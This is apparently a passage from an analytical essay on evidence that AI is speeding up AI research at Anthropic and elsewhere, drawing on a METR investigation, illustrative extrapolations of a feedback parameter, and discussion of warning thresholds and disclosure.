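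The measure was an internal version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the preceding twelve months. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

A year of progress at double speed puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a discontinuity, but the change in growth rate matters here because of what it implies about r.

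Suppose that AI causes 80% of the speed-up anywhere in METR's range, and that the simple formula applies. This gives the following, again as an illustration:

| Speed of progress | r | Years to r = 1 if r rises by 0.1 a year | Years to r = 1 if r doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.19 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 times | 0.44 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 0.62 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

How r grows matters more than how large it is now. The formula also assumes that every round of feedback has already arrived, so if more rounds are coming, the true r is higher than the value in the table. Bottlenecks would delay the dates or remove them altogether.

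Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the speed-up keeps compounding, reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, which is close to the fast case. She also explains why a twofold speed-up overall implies a much larger one for researchers. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power had each provided half of past progress. To double the total while computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms depend equally on researchers and on experiments, researchers must then work nine times as fast, because algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of their speed. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and guesses about ten by now because the easier ideas have already been found.

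By the same reasoning, a good measurement of researchers' speed would show an acceleration long before the ECI did. When overall progress is only 10% faster, which would be hard to distinguish from noise, algorithms are improving 20% faster and researchers are working 44% faster.

The measurements of that speed are poor, however. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, a Turkish news report, says that METR warned against treating such answers as proof and found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the critical stages of training new models.

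In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is much more confident than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, which need more computing power to train.

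### Who sees the figures

Companies keep some of their best models for internal use, so public scores lag behind the best models that exist. With a six-month delay, the gap is 7 or 8 points if scores rise 15 ECI points a year, and 15 points if they rise twice as fast, which is about a year's progress at the old rate.

Including unreleased models affects the shape of the trend as well as its level. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models can argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the trend shows a lasting acceleration instead. METR's investigators saw three internal models that were better than any public model.

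OpenAI's spending on AI for its own staff may also have given early notice of a new model. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which daily spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise that began in late July started when staff got the model that became Astra. If so, OpenAI's accounts contained a sign of the model more than a month before its release on 3 September. Willison posted the chart three days after the release.

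In Anthropic's case, the pace changed around October 2025, and the public learned of it in November 2026. The company had its own test scores throughout. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also warned that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

The public was told more about this than about the atomic bomb, since the company let outsiders in and they published an answer. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up mainly to AI, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for r.

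Anthropic's twofold threshold is the kind of alarm Grace recommended, one agreed on before it is needed. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. By early November, in a document for its planned stock market listing, it said it "may imminently" do so, while Cotra thought METR's report showed that it already had. Anthropic would have to act on the alarm, and it also holds most of the measurements that could trigger it.

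Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic suggests other companies reproduce its index and have third parties validate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for more specific data, including how much each company spends on AI that does research, which is not public, and how much computing power it has used to train its models since 2024. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

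Even complete records from one company might not be enough to detect the threshold. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can pass it together while each is below it alone. Suppose two equal laboratories each have an R of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would sustain an acceleration by itself, but together they have an R of 1.1. Neither would notice this without knowing how much it gains from the other.
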